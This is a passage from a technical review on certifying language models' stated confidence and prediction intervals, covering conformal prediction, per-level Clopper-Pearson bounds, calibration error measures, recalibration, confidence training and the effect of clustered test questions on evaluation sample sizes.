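QuantSightBench has a similar pattern. Most models had more than 80% coverage when the true answer was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% when it was above 100,000. Widening all the intervals by the same amount would make little sense, because a margin large enough to matter for an answer in the millions would make an interval around 5 useless.

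Hobor and colleagues avoid this by scaling the correction. Their score is the distance between the model's estimate and the truth, divided by the width of the stated interval. The corrected interval extends q times the stated width on each side of the estimate, so it is 2q times as wide as the original. They report that q was typically between 2 and 5 and describe this as a two- to fivefold expansion, but the corrected intervals are 4 to 10 times as wide.

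Scaling helps if the model gives wider intervals where its errors are larger. Qin and Andriushchenko found this tendency in every model they tested, though its strength varied a lot. But in *Predictive Credit* (2026), which tested forecasts of machine-learning experiments, the average width of one set of intervals grew more than ninefold while coverage rose only from 48.8% to 51.3%. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to predict how well algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' true confidence intervals, yet seven of the models had lower coverage than random guessing. If a model's intervals aren't wider where its errors are larger, scaling can still achieve the right average coverage, but only by making many intervals much wider than necessary.

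### Whether the corrected interval is enough

Someone who only wants a reliable range may not care whether the model's original interval was reliable, since it can be corrected, just as the owner of a thermometer that always reads two degrees low can add two degrees. For this reason, Hobor and colleagues advise always applying conformal prediction to such intervals. The model's estimates can still be useful when its confidence is unreliable. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found that six models' stated beliefs about real-world quantities were about as useful as five observations from the underlying data.

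This view is right when the task is fixed, labelled examples are available, and the user sees only the corrected interval. A hospital that uses a model to predict length of stay could meet all three conditions. It would then need to certify only the combination of model and correction.

The conditions are harder to meet when people ask a chatbot arbitrary questions. There may be no calibration set for the question, and the user reads the model's own range. A model that uses its confidence to decide whether to search for more information also acts before anyone corrects the final answer. In these cases, it matters whether the stated interval is trustworthy. Qin and Andriushchenko similarly say that conformal prediction wraps an existing predictor and does not test whether a model can produce calibrated intervals itself. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026)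 also describes the calibration as supplied from outside.

Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 labelled calibration examples for each model and subject, but a finite interval with guaranteed 95% coverage requires at least 19. With 15, even using the largest score as the cutoff guarantees only 15/16, or 93.75%, coverage.

### Intervals around a language model's ratings

The corrected interval could be enough for rating written work. Developers often use a language model as a judge, for example to score summaries from 1 to 5, and want to know how far its score might be from a human rating. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine conformal methods for putting 90% intervals around such scores.

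The researchers in this study compute intervals from the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible ratings. They fit a model that predicts the human rating from those probabilities, and use examples rated by people to set the interval's width. The guarantee concerns the relationship between the probabilities and human ratings. It doesn't certify stated confidence, because the judge never states an interval.

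With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one standard method produced intervals for the factual consistency of summaries that averaged 1.15 points wide and had 94.2% coverage. The intervals for coherence were 2.87 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points. On four reasoning datasets with about 200 examples each, the average widths were between 3.0 and 3.8 points, so the intervals ruled out very little.

Some of the other methods gave narrower intervals, but their coverage was well below 90%. On a reasoning dataset, one averaged an interval width of 1.86 points and coverage of only 68.9% over 30 random splits. Random splitting makes the calibration and test examples exchangeable, so a valid conformal procedure should not fall this far short on average. The most likely cause is how the method was fitted or implemented. Methods called "conformal" still need to be checked against the conditions of the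 proof.

Sheng and colleagues also adjust the ends of each interval, because human ratings take only certain values. When ratings are whole numbers, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3, so shrinking it to that value loses no coverage. Expanding it to the range 2 to 4 can only add coverage. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), which combines several judges, found that this kind of adjustment brought coverage close to or above 90% in most cases.

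Sheng and colleagues found that the midpoint of the interval was often closer to the human rating than the judge's original score was. Showing the judge the interval and asking it to score the text again did not reliably improve its judgment.

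## Checking the probabilities a model states for its answers

To certify the probabilities a model states, an examiner can group its answers by stated percentage and bound the error rate in each group. This takes a few hundred independent examples for a claim of 99%, and ten times as many for 99.9%. Passing the test shows that the percentages match the model's accuracy on average, but they can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

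### Why coverage does not settle the matter

When an answer can only be right or wrong, a prediction set that contains both outcomes is always correct and says nothing.

Suppose a model states 90% for every answer but is right only 70% of the time. A procedure could return the set {right} on a random third of the questions and {right, wrong} on the rest. Its coverage would be 0.7 × 1/3 + 2/3 = 90%, even though the model's stated confidence is 20 points too high.

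Coverage can also look correct when every set is as small as possible. Suppose a model states 99% confidence for half of its answers and 81% for the other half, and is right 90% of the time in both halves. The set {right} has 90% coverage, which matches the average stated confidence, but each stated confidence is nine points off.

A certificate of calibration therefore has to bound the gap at each percentage that the model states. With Z equal to 1 for a right answer, as before, the requirement is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set,

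|P(Z = 1 | stated probability = p) − p| ≤ ε for every p that the model states.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, use the term conditional calibration when the gap between the stated probability and the true rate must be small for every stated value. A weaker version requires a small gap only for most cases. In their example, a predictor states 20% in nine cases out of ten, where the true rate is 30%, and 80% in the tenth, where the true rate is 60%. The gap is 10 points for 90% of cases, but a certificate for every stated value needs a tolerance of 20 points. The difference matters because people may act on the rare, confident statements.

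### Why the scores have to repeat

Without assumptions about the distribution, such a certificate is possible only if the model's scores fall into discrete levels. To see why, suppose each answer's score has so many decimals that no two scores in the calibration set are equal, and that about half of the answers are right in every part of the scale.

Two explanations fit these data equally well. Each answer may have a 50% chance of being right, or some exact scores may always go with right answers and others always with wrong ones, in a pattern too fine for the sample to reveal. A new answer with a score of 0.5137 has a 50% chance of being right under the first explanation, and either a 0% or a 100% chance under the second. Only multiple answers with the same score could distinguish the two explanations, and the sample contains no repeated scores.

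Gupta and colleagues turned this into an impossibility theorem. It applies to any recalibration method that maps different scores to different probabilities, such as temperature scaling or Platt scaling. For such a method to work on every distribution with a 5% chance of failure, its tolerance must be at least 22.5 percentage points, however large the calibration set. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues proved a finite-sample version in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025). Unless the outcomes are nearly certain, a procedure that guarantees a small average gap from n examples must usually return a predictor that takes at most about n² distinct values on most inputs.

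The theorem is a serious obstacle for token probabilities, which are effectively continuous. An analyst can avoid it by sorting the probabilities into bins, but the certificate then applies to the average answer in a bin, not to each score.

Stated percentages already come in discrete levels. A model asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 has only 101 options, and most models use far fewer. In Shen's study of small models, each model used about 20 distinct values per task on average.

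### A bound for each stated percentage

The procedure needs only the Clopper-Pearson bound, which the previous sections applied to a whole sample.

1. Sort the answers in the calibration set into B groups by stated percentage. Merge percentages that the model rarely uses, without looking at which answers are right.
2. In each group, count the answers and the errors.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on each group's error rate, using δ/B in place of δ. To check for underconfidence as well, compute a lower bound too and use δ/(2B) for each.
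4. Compare the bounds with the stated percentages.

Suppose a model states its confidence using five percentages, and 20 of its 200 answers marked "90% sure" are wrong. Considered alone, this group has a 95% upper bound of 14.2% on its error rate. Splitting the 5% error probability across all five groups (δ/B = 0.01) raises the bound to 16.0%, which certifies that answers marked "90% sure" are right at least 84% of the time.

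The correction is necessary because each group adds another bound that can fail. If bounds are independent and each fails 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 23% with five groups and 64% with 20. Dividing δ by the number of groups keeps this chance at 5% or less, and it loosens each bound only slightly because the bound depends weakly on δ.

Having fewer examples in each group costs much more. Gupta and Ramdas analysed a related method that replaces each group's score with the share of right answers in it. With n examples divided equally into B groups, the tolerance is

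ε = √( ln(2B/δ) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ),

where the brackets mean rounding down. At δ = 0.1, this is about 11 points for 1,000 examples in five groups, and 6 points for 20,000 examples in 22 groups. They also proved that an analyst can use the same examples to set the group boundaries and to estimate the rates, as long as the few examples that mark the boundaries are left out of the estimates. This reduced the number of examples needed for a tolerance of 10 points in ten groups to 2,900. An earlier analysis, which split the data, needed about 17,500 for a weaker guarantee.

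The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when errors are rare. If a model gets all 299 answers right, a one-sided Hoeffding bound at δ = 0.05 still allows an error rate of up to 7%. The exact binomial bound allows only 1%, so it is much better for checking high stated confidence.

### How many answers it takes

With no errors in n answers, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate is at most r when (1 − r)ⁿ is at most 0.05. Certifying "99% sure" therefore takes 299 answers without an error, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Certifying "99.9% sure" takes 2,995. The number required is about 3/r.

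| Stated confidence | Error-free answers needed, one group | Five groups | Twenty groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 | 57 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 | 117 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 | 597 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5,989 |

These numbers count answers at the given percentage, not questions. If the model gives "99%" for one in ten answers, the examiner needs about 2,990 questions to collect 299 such answers. A single error raises the number of answers needed for one group from 299 to 473.

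As with stated intervals, a perfectly calibrated model would usually fail this test. A model that is right 99.9% of the time passes 74% of the time, even though it is underconfident.

Calibrated models can also pass if the test allows an error rate slightly above the stated one. For example, to certify that answers given with 99% confidence are wrong at most 2% of the time, the examiner can collect 1,000 of them and accept up to 12 errors. A model with a true error rate of 1% then passes about four times in five.

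### Expected calibration error

Most studies of stated confidence report a single number instead of a bound for each percentage. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by how often the model states each value. In practice, researchers sort the answers into bins and compute

ECE ≈ Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average stated confidence in bin b|,

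where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. If every group's gap is at most ε, the ECE is at most ε too, so the certificate above also bounds the true ECE. The reverse does not hold. In Gupta and Ramdas's example with gaps of 10 and 20 points, the ECE is 11 points, which hides most of the error in the smaller group.

The sample estimate does not certify even the average. One problem is that chance differences between accuracy and confidence, in either direction, count as miscalibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected gap of 13 points in a bin of five answers marked 80%.

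Wide bins can cause the opposite error by hiding miscalibration. Suppose a model states 91% confidence for half of the answers in a bin and gets 99% of them right, then states 99% for the other half and gets 91% right. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so its measured gap is zero, even though the stated confidence is off by eight points in each half.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, show how much the first problem matters. They asked four open models for answers and confidence on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. With 20 bins, the usual ECE estimates were 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%. The paper's confidence intervals, which are for a version of ECE that averages squared gaps, included zero for the last three models, so those models' estimates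 were compatible with perfect calibration.

That does not certify the three models, because an interval that includes zero may also include large errors. The intervals are also valid only asymptotically, and only if accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals for ECE contain the true value too rarely, especially when the model is close to calibrated. The Bayesian bootstrap would probably have the same weakness, since reweighting the data adds further random gaps between confidence and accuracy in every bin.

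Some researchers have proposed measures that are easier to estimate. Rossellini and colleagues define the Cutoff Calibration Error as the largest value, over all ranges of confidence, of

|E[(Z − p) × 1{p is in the range}]|,

where p is the stated probability and the last factor is 1 for answers in the range and 0 otherwise. A small value guarantees that someone who acts whenever confidence exceeds a threshold could not do much better by adjusting the model's probabilities, as long as the adjustment keeps them in the same order. The measure can be estimated even for continuous scores, with an error of at most

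(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.71, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 200,000 examples. The true error is probably much smaller than the proof allows, but a certificate can only use what someone has proved. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) and *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) propose further measures with both properties. For stated percentages, the exact bound in each group is simpler and needs no new measure.

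### Certificates for eleven small models

Shen studied how to use stated confidence to decide whether a model should answer a question or pass it to a person. The model answers if its confidence reaches a threshold. The certificate is an upper bound on the error rate among those answers.

The study covered eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered the school science questions of ARC-Challenge and the questions of TruthfulQA, giving 25,168 predictions in total. Shen set aside 200 questions from each task for calibration and used the rest for testing, 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the first option was correct for all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

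For each candidate threshold, Shen computed the Clopper-Pearson bound on the error rate of the calibration answers above it, dividing δ = 0.05 by the number of candidates, and then chose the lowest threshold whose bound was within the error budget. With a budget of 20%, this procedure certified only three of the 22 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Share of test questions answered | Error rate on those questions |
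|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a budget of 10%, it certified none, partly because the calibration sets were small. With 200 answers and 20 candidate thresholds, the bound stays below 10% only if a model makes at most 8 errors, or 4%. The best model's error rate on the science questions was about 8%, so it would have needed more than 3,000 calibration questions to have a good chance of passing. No amount of data would have helped most of the other models at either budget, because their error rates were too high and their confidence did not identify the errors.

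These certificates are weaker than certificates of calibration. A bound on all answers above a threshold limits only their average error rate across several stated percentages. A 20% error budget is also loose for answers that the model marks 90% or 95%, which would be wrong only 10% or 5% of the time if the model were calibrated.

The thresholds also failed to carry over from one task to the other. Shen took thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge for a 20% budget and applied them to TruthfulQA with five of the models. All five exceeded the budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The certificates assume that the questions come from the same distribution, so they do not rule out such overruns.

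### Calibrated but uninformative

Recalibration can correct the confidence percentages that models state. In every combination of model and task, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%, regardless of accuracy. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to that range.

Temperature scaling, the simplest repair Shen tried, divides the log-odds of each stated probability by a constant T. When T is greater than 1, this moves every probability toward 50% but never past it. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, temperature scaling therefore can't reduce its ECE below the difference between 50% and its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions, which made this limit 27.6%, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 28.3%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another,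 so it can move probabilities below 50%. It reduced the same model's ECE to 6.0%.

Neither method can improve the ranking of right answers over wrong ones. Let g be any strictly increasing function that turns stated confidence into a corrected figure. An answer has confidence of at least t exactly when its corrected confidence is at least g(t), so thresholds can select exactly the same groups of answers before and after the correction. For example, if the most confident half of the answers had an error rate of 30% before the correction, it has the same error rate afterwards.

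Researchers measure discrimination, the quality of the ranking, with AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random confidence gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers by stated confidence, so a strictly increasing correction leaves it unchanged.

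In Shen's study, AUROC was close to 0.5 for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and at most 0.66 for any model. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for finding its errors.

In the extreme case, a model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Some of Shen's recalibrated models came close to this. After Platt scaling, Qwen2.5-0.5B had an ECE of only 2.2% on the science questions, with an accuracy of 33.7% and an AUROC of 0.522. A user could learn from its stated probabilities that about a third of its answers are right, but very little about which ones.

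Weak discrimination also limits how much recalibration helps when thresholds are moved between tasks. Shen recalibrated each model separately for each task, then moved thresholds between tasks. Gemma 3 12B's excess error fell from 12.6 points to 0.9, though it then answered only about a third of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B's excess error stayed near 30 points because its confidence was similar for right and wrong answers.

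Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a rising step function to the data. It can give several stated percentages the same corrected value and so lose some of the ranking. In Shen's study, it reduced the average number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one.

### Confidence in larger models

Larger models discriminate better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models are no longer the newest, but they are far more capable than Shen's.

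The main measure is the Brier score, which is lower for better calibration and for better discrimination. A model that always states its own accuracy, a, as its confidence gets a score of a(1 − a). Comparing a model's Brier score with this baseline shows how much the model improves its score by varying its stated confidence between answers.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its accuracy | ECE |
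|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro but had the same Brier score to three decimals, because its confidence separated right from wrong answers better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages were no more useful overall than a single percentage stated for every answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse than that. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%.

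A model's accuracy therefore does not determine how good its stated confidence is, and neither does its release date. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in the study and had the worst score of all. The human comparison is rough because it comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question.

None of these results can certify a model's stated confidence. If 200 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.07 by chance alone, and somewhat less if the answers are concentrated in fewer bins. The ECE figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Standard are in that range, so on their own they cannot show whether the models are miscalibrated, though Claude Opus 4.6 did tend to be underconfident on all four kinds of question. Flash-Lite's estimated ECE of 0.344 is too large to be due to chance.

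The bounds for each bin would also be wide. If a bin has 20 answers and no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 14%, or 23% after correcting for ten bins. Running each question three times does not triple the evidence, because the questions are the same. A benchmark of this size can reveal severe overconfidence, but it is much too small to confirm a stated confidence of 99%.

### Training models to state their confidence

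Since recalibration with an increasing function cannot improve discrimination, any improvement has to come from changing what the model states. Several groups have tried to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from rewards. One method gives a reward of

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer stated at 95% earns −0.90, while a wrong answer stated at 20% earns −0.04. For a fixed chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when c equals that chance.

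*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* identifies an obstacle to this method. Before training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning can only reward statements the model makes, and the expected update toward or away from a value is proportional to how often the model states it. A model that outputs "30%" once in a thousand responses therefore learns very slowly to output it more often.

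The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training beforehand. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still the success rate, 0.6, but the model also learns to tell its right responses from its wrong ones. Training uses equal numbers of responses for each target value so that the model learns to use the whole scale.

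The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B with eight mathematics benchmarks, similar to the training data, and eight benchmarks of other kinds.

| | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 0.719 | 46.9% | 0.657 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.5% | 0.824 | 31.2% | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 8.6% | 0.863 | 18.2% | 0.713 |

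CalibSFT improved both measures for all five reinforcement learning methods in the study. But the average gap on unfamiliar tasks was still 18 points with the method shown here. The training also doesn't guarantee a limit on the gap for the next task, so a trained model needs a certificate as much as an untrained one does.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a model with the opposite fault to the one that always states its average accuracy. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often it would answer a trivia question correctly in ten attempts. The first, preregistered version used only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

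Cacioli then included the other questions in an unplanned, exploratory experiment. AUROC rose to 0.774, although accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The model now stated almost nothing but 5% and 95%. Its answers marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time. The two levels separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but both percentages were off by 17 to 18 points.

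An examiner can easily repair this fault by replacing "5%" with 22% and "95%" with 77%, which doesn't change the ranking. Each level had nearly 500 test answers, so if the questions are independent, exact binomial bounds put both new figures within about five points of the true rates, with 95% confidence for the pair. As with corrected intervals, the certificate applies to the replacement figures, and the model's own "95%" is still false.

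## Errors that are correlated across inputs

If the questions in a calibration set come in groups that share a passage, a template or a missing fact, 1,000 answers can provide as little evidence as 50 independent ones. An examiner who knows the groups can correct for this by treating each group as a single unit. The corrected bound still limits only the average error rate, so a model that satisfies it can make many errors at once.

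### Answers that share one unknown error rate

Correlated errors don't always invalidate a certificate. Suppose a company tosses a coin to choose between two versions of a model, one wrong on 2% of questions and the other on 10%, and the examiner doesn't know which it chose. Before any testing, the chance of an error on a given question is 6%. After one error, the chance of an error on the next question is 8.7%, because the first error makes the worse version more likely, so the errors are correlated. But once the company has chosen a version, that version's errors on randomly drawn questions are independent, and the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for either version.

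De Finetti's theorem says that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure. For answers that are right or wrong, there is a distribution μ over error rates r such that any particular sequence of n answers with k errors has probability

∫ rᵏ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(r).

We can therefore generate the sequence by drawing r once and then drawing every answer independently at that rate. The correlation between two answers is Var(r) / (p(1 − p)), where p is the average of r. It is about 0.03 in the example. This correlation is harmless as long as r is the same in deployment as in the test. If the company tossed the coin again before release, it could apply a bound computed for the 2% version to the 10% version.

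Grouping questions by passage has the same effect as tossing a new coin for each passage and applying the result to every question about it. Two questions about the same passage share a toss, while questions about different passages do not, so shuffling the questions changes their joint distribution and the full set is not exchangeable. If deployment brings new passages, each has a new toss, and the examiner needs to know how the tosses tend to come out. The calibration set contains only as many tosses as it has passages.

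The groups would not matter if the model faced the same ones in deployment. For example, a help desk might answer questions about the same 50 manuals for years. Test questions drawn at random from its traffic are independent draws from the deployment distribution, even though many of them concern the same manual.

### Fifty questions in twenty wordings

Suppose an examiner writes 50 questions, rewords each in 20 ways, and finds that the model answers all 1,000 correctly. If the answers were independent, the 95% upper bound on the model's error rate would be 0.30%. But if the model always gets either all 20 versions of a question right or all 20 wrong, the examiner has only 50 independent results, and the bound is 5.8%.

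Certifying the lower figure, an error rate below 0.30%, would often be wrong. If the model fails on 1% of questions, a sample of 50 contains no failures about 60% of the time, and the examiner would wrongly certify that error rate each time, although the certificate's stated chance of being wrong is 5%.

Conformal thresholds have the same problem. If 1,000 calibration scores consist of 50 distinct scores, each repeated 20 times, the usual threshold for 99% coverage is the 991st smallest, which is the largest of the 50. Average coverage is then 50/51, or 98.0%, so the intervals miss twice as often as they should. At 90% the average is still correct, but coverage varies far more from one calibration set to the next. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives the exact distribution of coverage for repeated items, which is Beta(46, 5) for the 90% threshold. Its standard deviation is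 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 independent scores, and the chance of coverage below 88% rises from 2% to 27%.

### The design effect

Most groups are less extreme, and survey statisticians have a standard formula for them. Let m be the number of answers in each group, p the error rate, and ρ the correlation between the errors of two answers in the same group. Each answer contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the group's error count, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1 − p). The total is

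m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size. For groups of 20 with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 149 independent ones. Adding more rewordings to each group would barely help, because with 50 groups the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167.

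When groups differ in size, the average size is the wrong value for m because large groups contain far more pairs. Noonan shows that if ρ is the same in every group, m should be the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 questions come from separate passages and the other 500 come from ten passages with 50 questions each. The average group has about two questions, which at ρ = 0.3 gives an effective sample size of 776, while the correct value of m gives 120.

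With an effective sample size of 149 and no errors, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives a bound of 2.0%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this use of the effective sample size a heuristic, because the design effect describes only a variance. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own error rate drawn from a beta distribution. For 50 error-free groups of 20 with ρ = 0.3, that model gives a bound of 1.0%. Both calculations need a value for ρ, which cannot be estimated from a sample without errors because ρ measures whether errors occur together.

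The bound of 5.8% holds for any value of ρ. The probability that a group has no errors is at most 1 − p, the probability that any single answer in it is right. The probability of 50 error-free groups is therefore at most (1 − p)⁵⁰, however the answers within a group depend on each other. To get a bound below 5.8% from the same sample, one has to justify an assumption about ρ, for instance with data from a similar test in which the model did make errors.

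For conformal prediction, the relevant correlation is between whether one question's score falls below the threshold and whether the score of another question in the same group does. This correlation can change with the coverage level. In a collection of documents that Noonan analysed, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for a threshold at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile. The correlation between the scores themselves can be misleading. Among 11,873 reading questions grouped by paragraph, the estimated correlation between scores was almost zero, but the correlation between whether they fell below the 90th percentile was 0.064. Noonan's variance formula is a large-sample result, so it helps in planning a calibration set but does not certify coverage.

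### Measured clustering in evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought these methods to language-model evaluations. The usual standard error treats every question as independent. The clustered version adds up the deviations from the average score within each group before squaring them:

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )²,

where s_ic is the score on question i in group c and s̄ is the overall average. If the model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the deviations in that group add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

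Miller computed the usual and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which includes each mathematics problem in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects.

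Later studies have found heavier clustering. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules, and estimated that the questions carry as much information as about 130 independent ones. The three best models scored within one point of each other, and rule-level tests could not distinguish them. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, close to the value in the worked example.

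| Evaluation | Answers | Groups | Approximate effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 2,890 |
| DiagnosticIQ | 6,690 | 118 | 130 |
| Who Gets Named | 2,400 | 120 | 407 |

Asking one model the same question repeatedly produces some of the strongest correlations. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times and found that the ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at the least random output setting. Treating the 6,750 nearly identical results as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

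Repeating questions still helps somewhat when a model's answers vary. In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Unlimited repetition would then cut the variance of the average score by two-thirds, as much as tripling the number of questions would.

Very weak correlation can matter too if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on the leaderboard of MMLU-Pro, an exam with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. The median within-subject correlation of the difference between two models' scores was only 0.001, but that was enough for a design effect of 1.88. For one pair of models, the design effect was 31.5 because most of the gap between them came from particular subjects. These estimates are uncertain because there are only 14 groups.

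A certificate also has to use the same unit as the claim it supports. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a test in which Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. That interval describes prompts, but users receive responses, and the published figures don't show what share of responses were harmful. For one of the four prompts, only about half of the sampled responses were a problem.

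*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) wrote for NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions similar to them. A certificate for new questions concerns generalized accuracy, which has wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

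The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how much results vary between questions and how much they vary when a model answers the same question again. Keller and colleagues fitted them to the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. Mixed models can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions, and the intervals are reliable only if those assumptions hold.

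Other guidance covers groups in less detail. A NIST draft on automated benchmarks recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov, a trade publication. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to prefer diverse test items, so that quirks shared by many items affect the results less. Interpreting results is outside its scope.

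### Bounds that treat each group as one unit

The simplest fix is to choose one question at random from each group and discard the rest. The choice must not depend on the model's answers. If the groups are drawn independently from one population, the chosen questions are i.i.d., so every guarantee for i.i.d. data applies, including the Clopper-Pearson bound and the data-conditional guarantee for conformal prediction. With 50 groups and no errors among the chosen questions, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%.

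Discarding 950 of 1,000 answers wastes information when the correlation within groups is weak. The examiner can instead compute the error rate in each group and treat it as a graded loss between 0 and 1. The 50 losses are independent even when answers within a group are correlated, so the Bayesian bootstrap with an added worst-case outcome applies. The Dirichlet weights go to the 50 groups and to one imaginary group in which every answer is wrong. The 95% quantile of the weighted average is a valid upper bound for any number of groups, by a theorem that Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026.

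If the model gets exactly one of the 20 questions wrong in every group, the bound from the group averages is 10.5%. Choosing one question per group would typically give two or three errors in 50, for a bound of 12.1% or 14.8%. When answers within a group always agree, the two methods give the same bound. In the earlier case of 100 documents with ten questions each, where the model got every question wrong on five documents, both give 10.2%.

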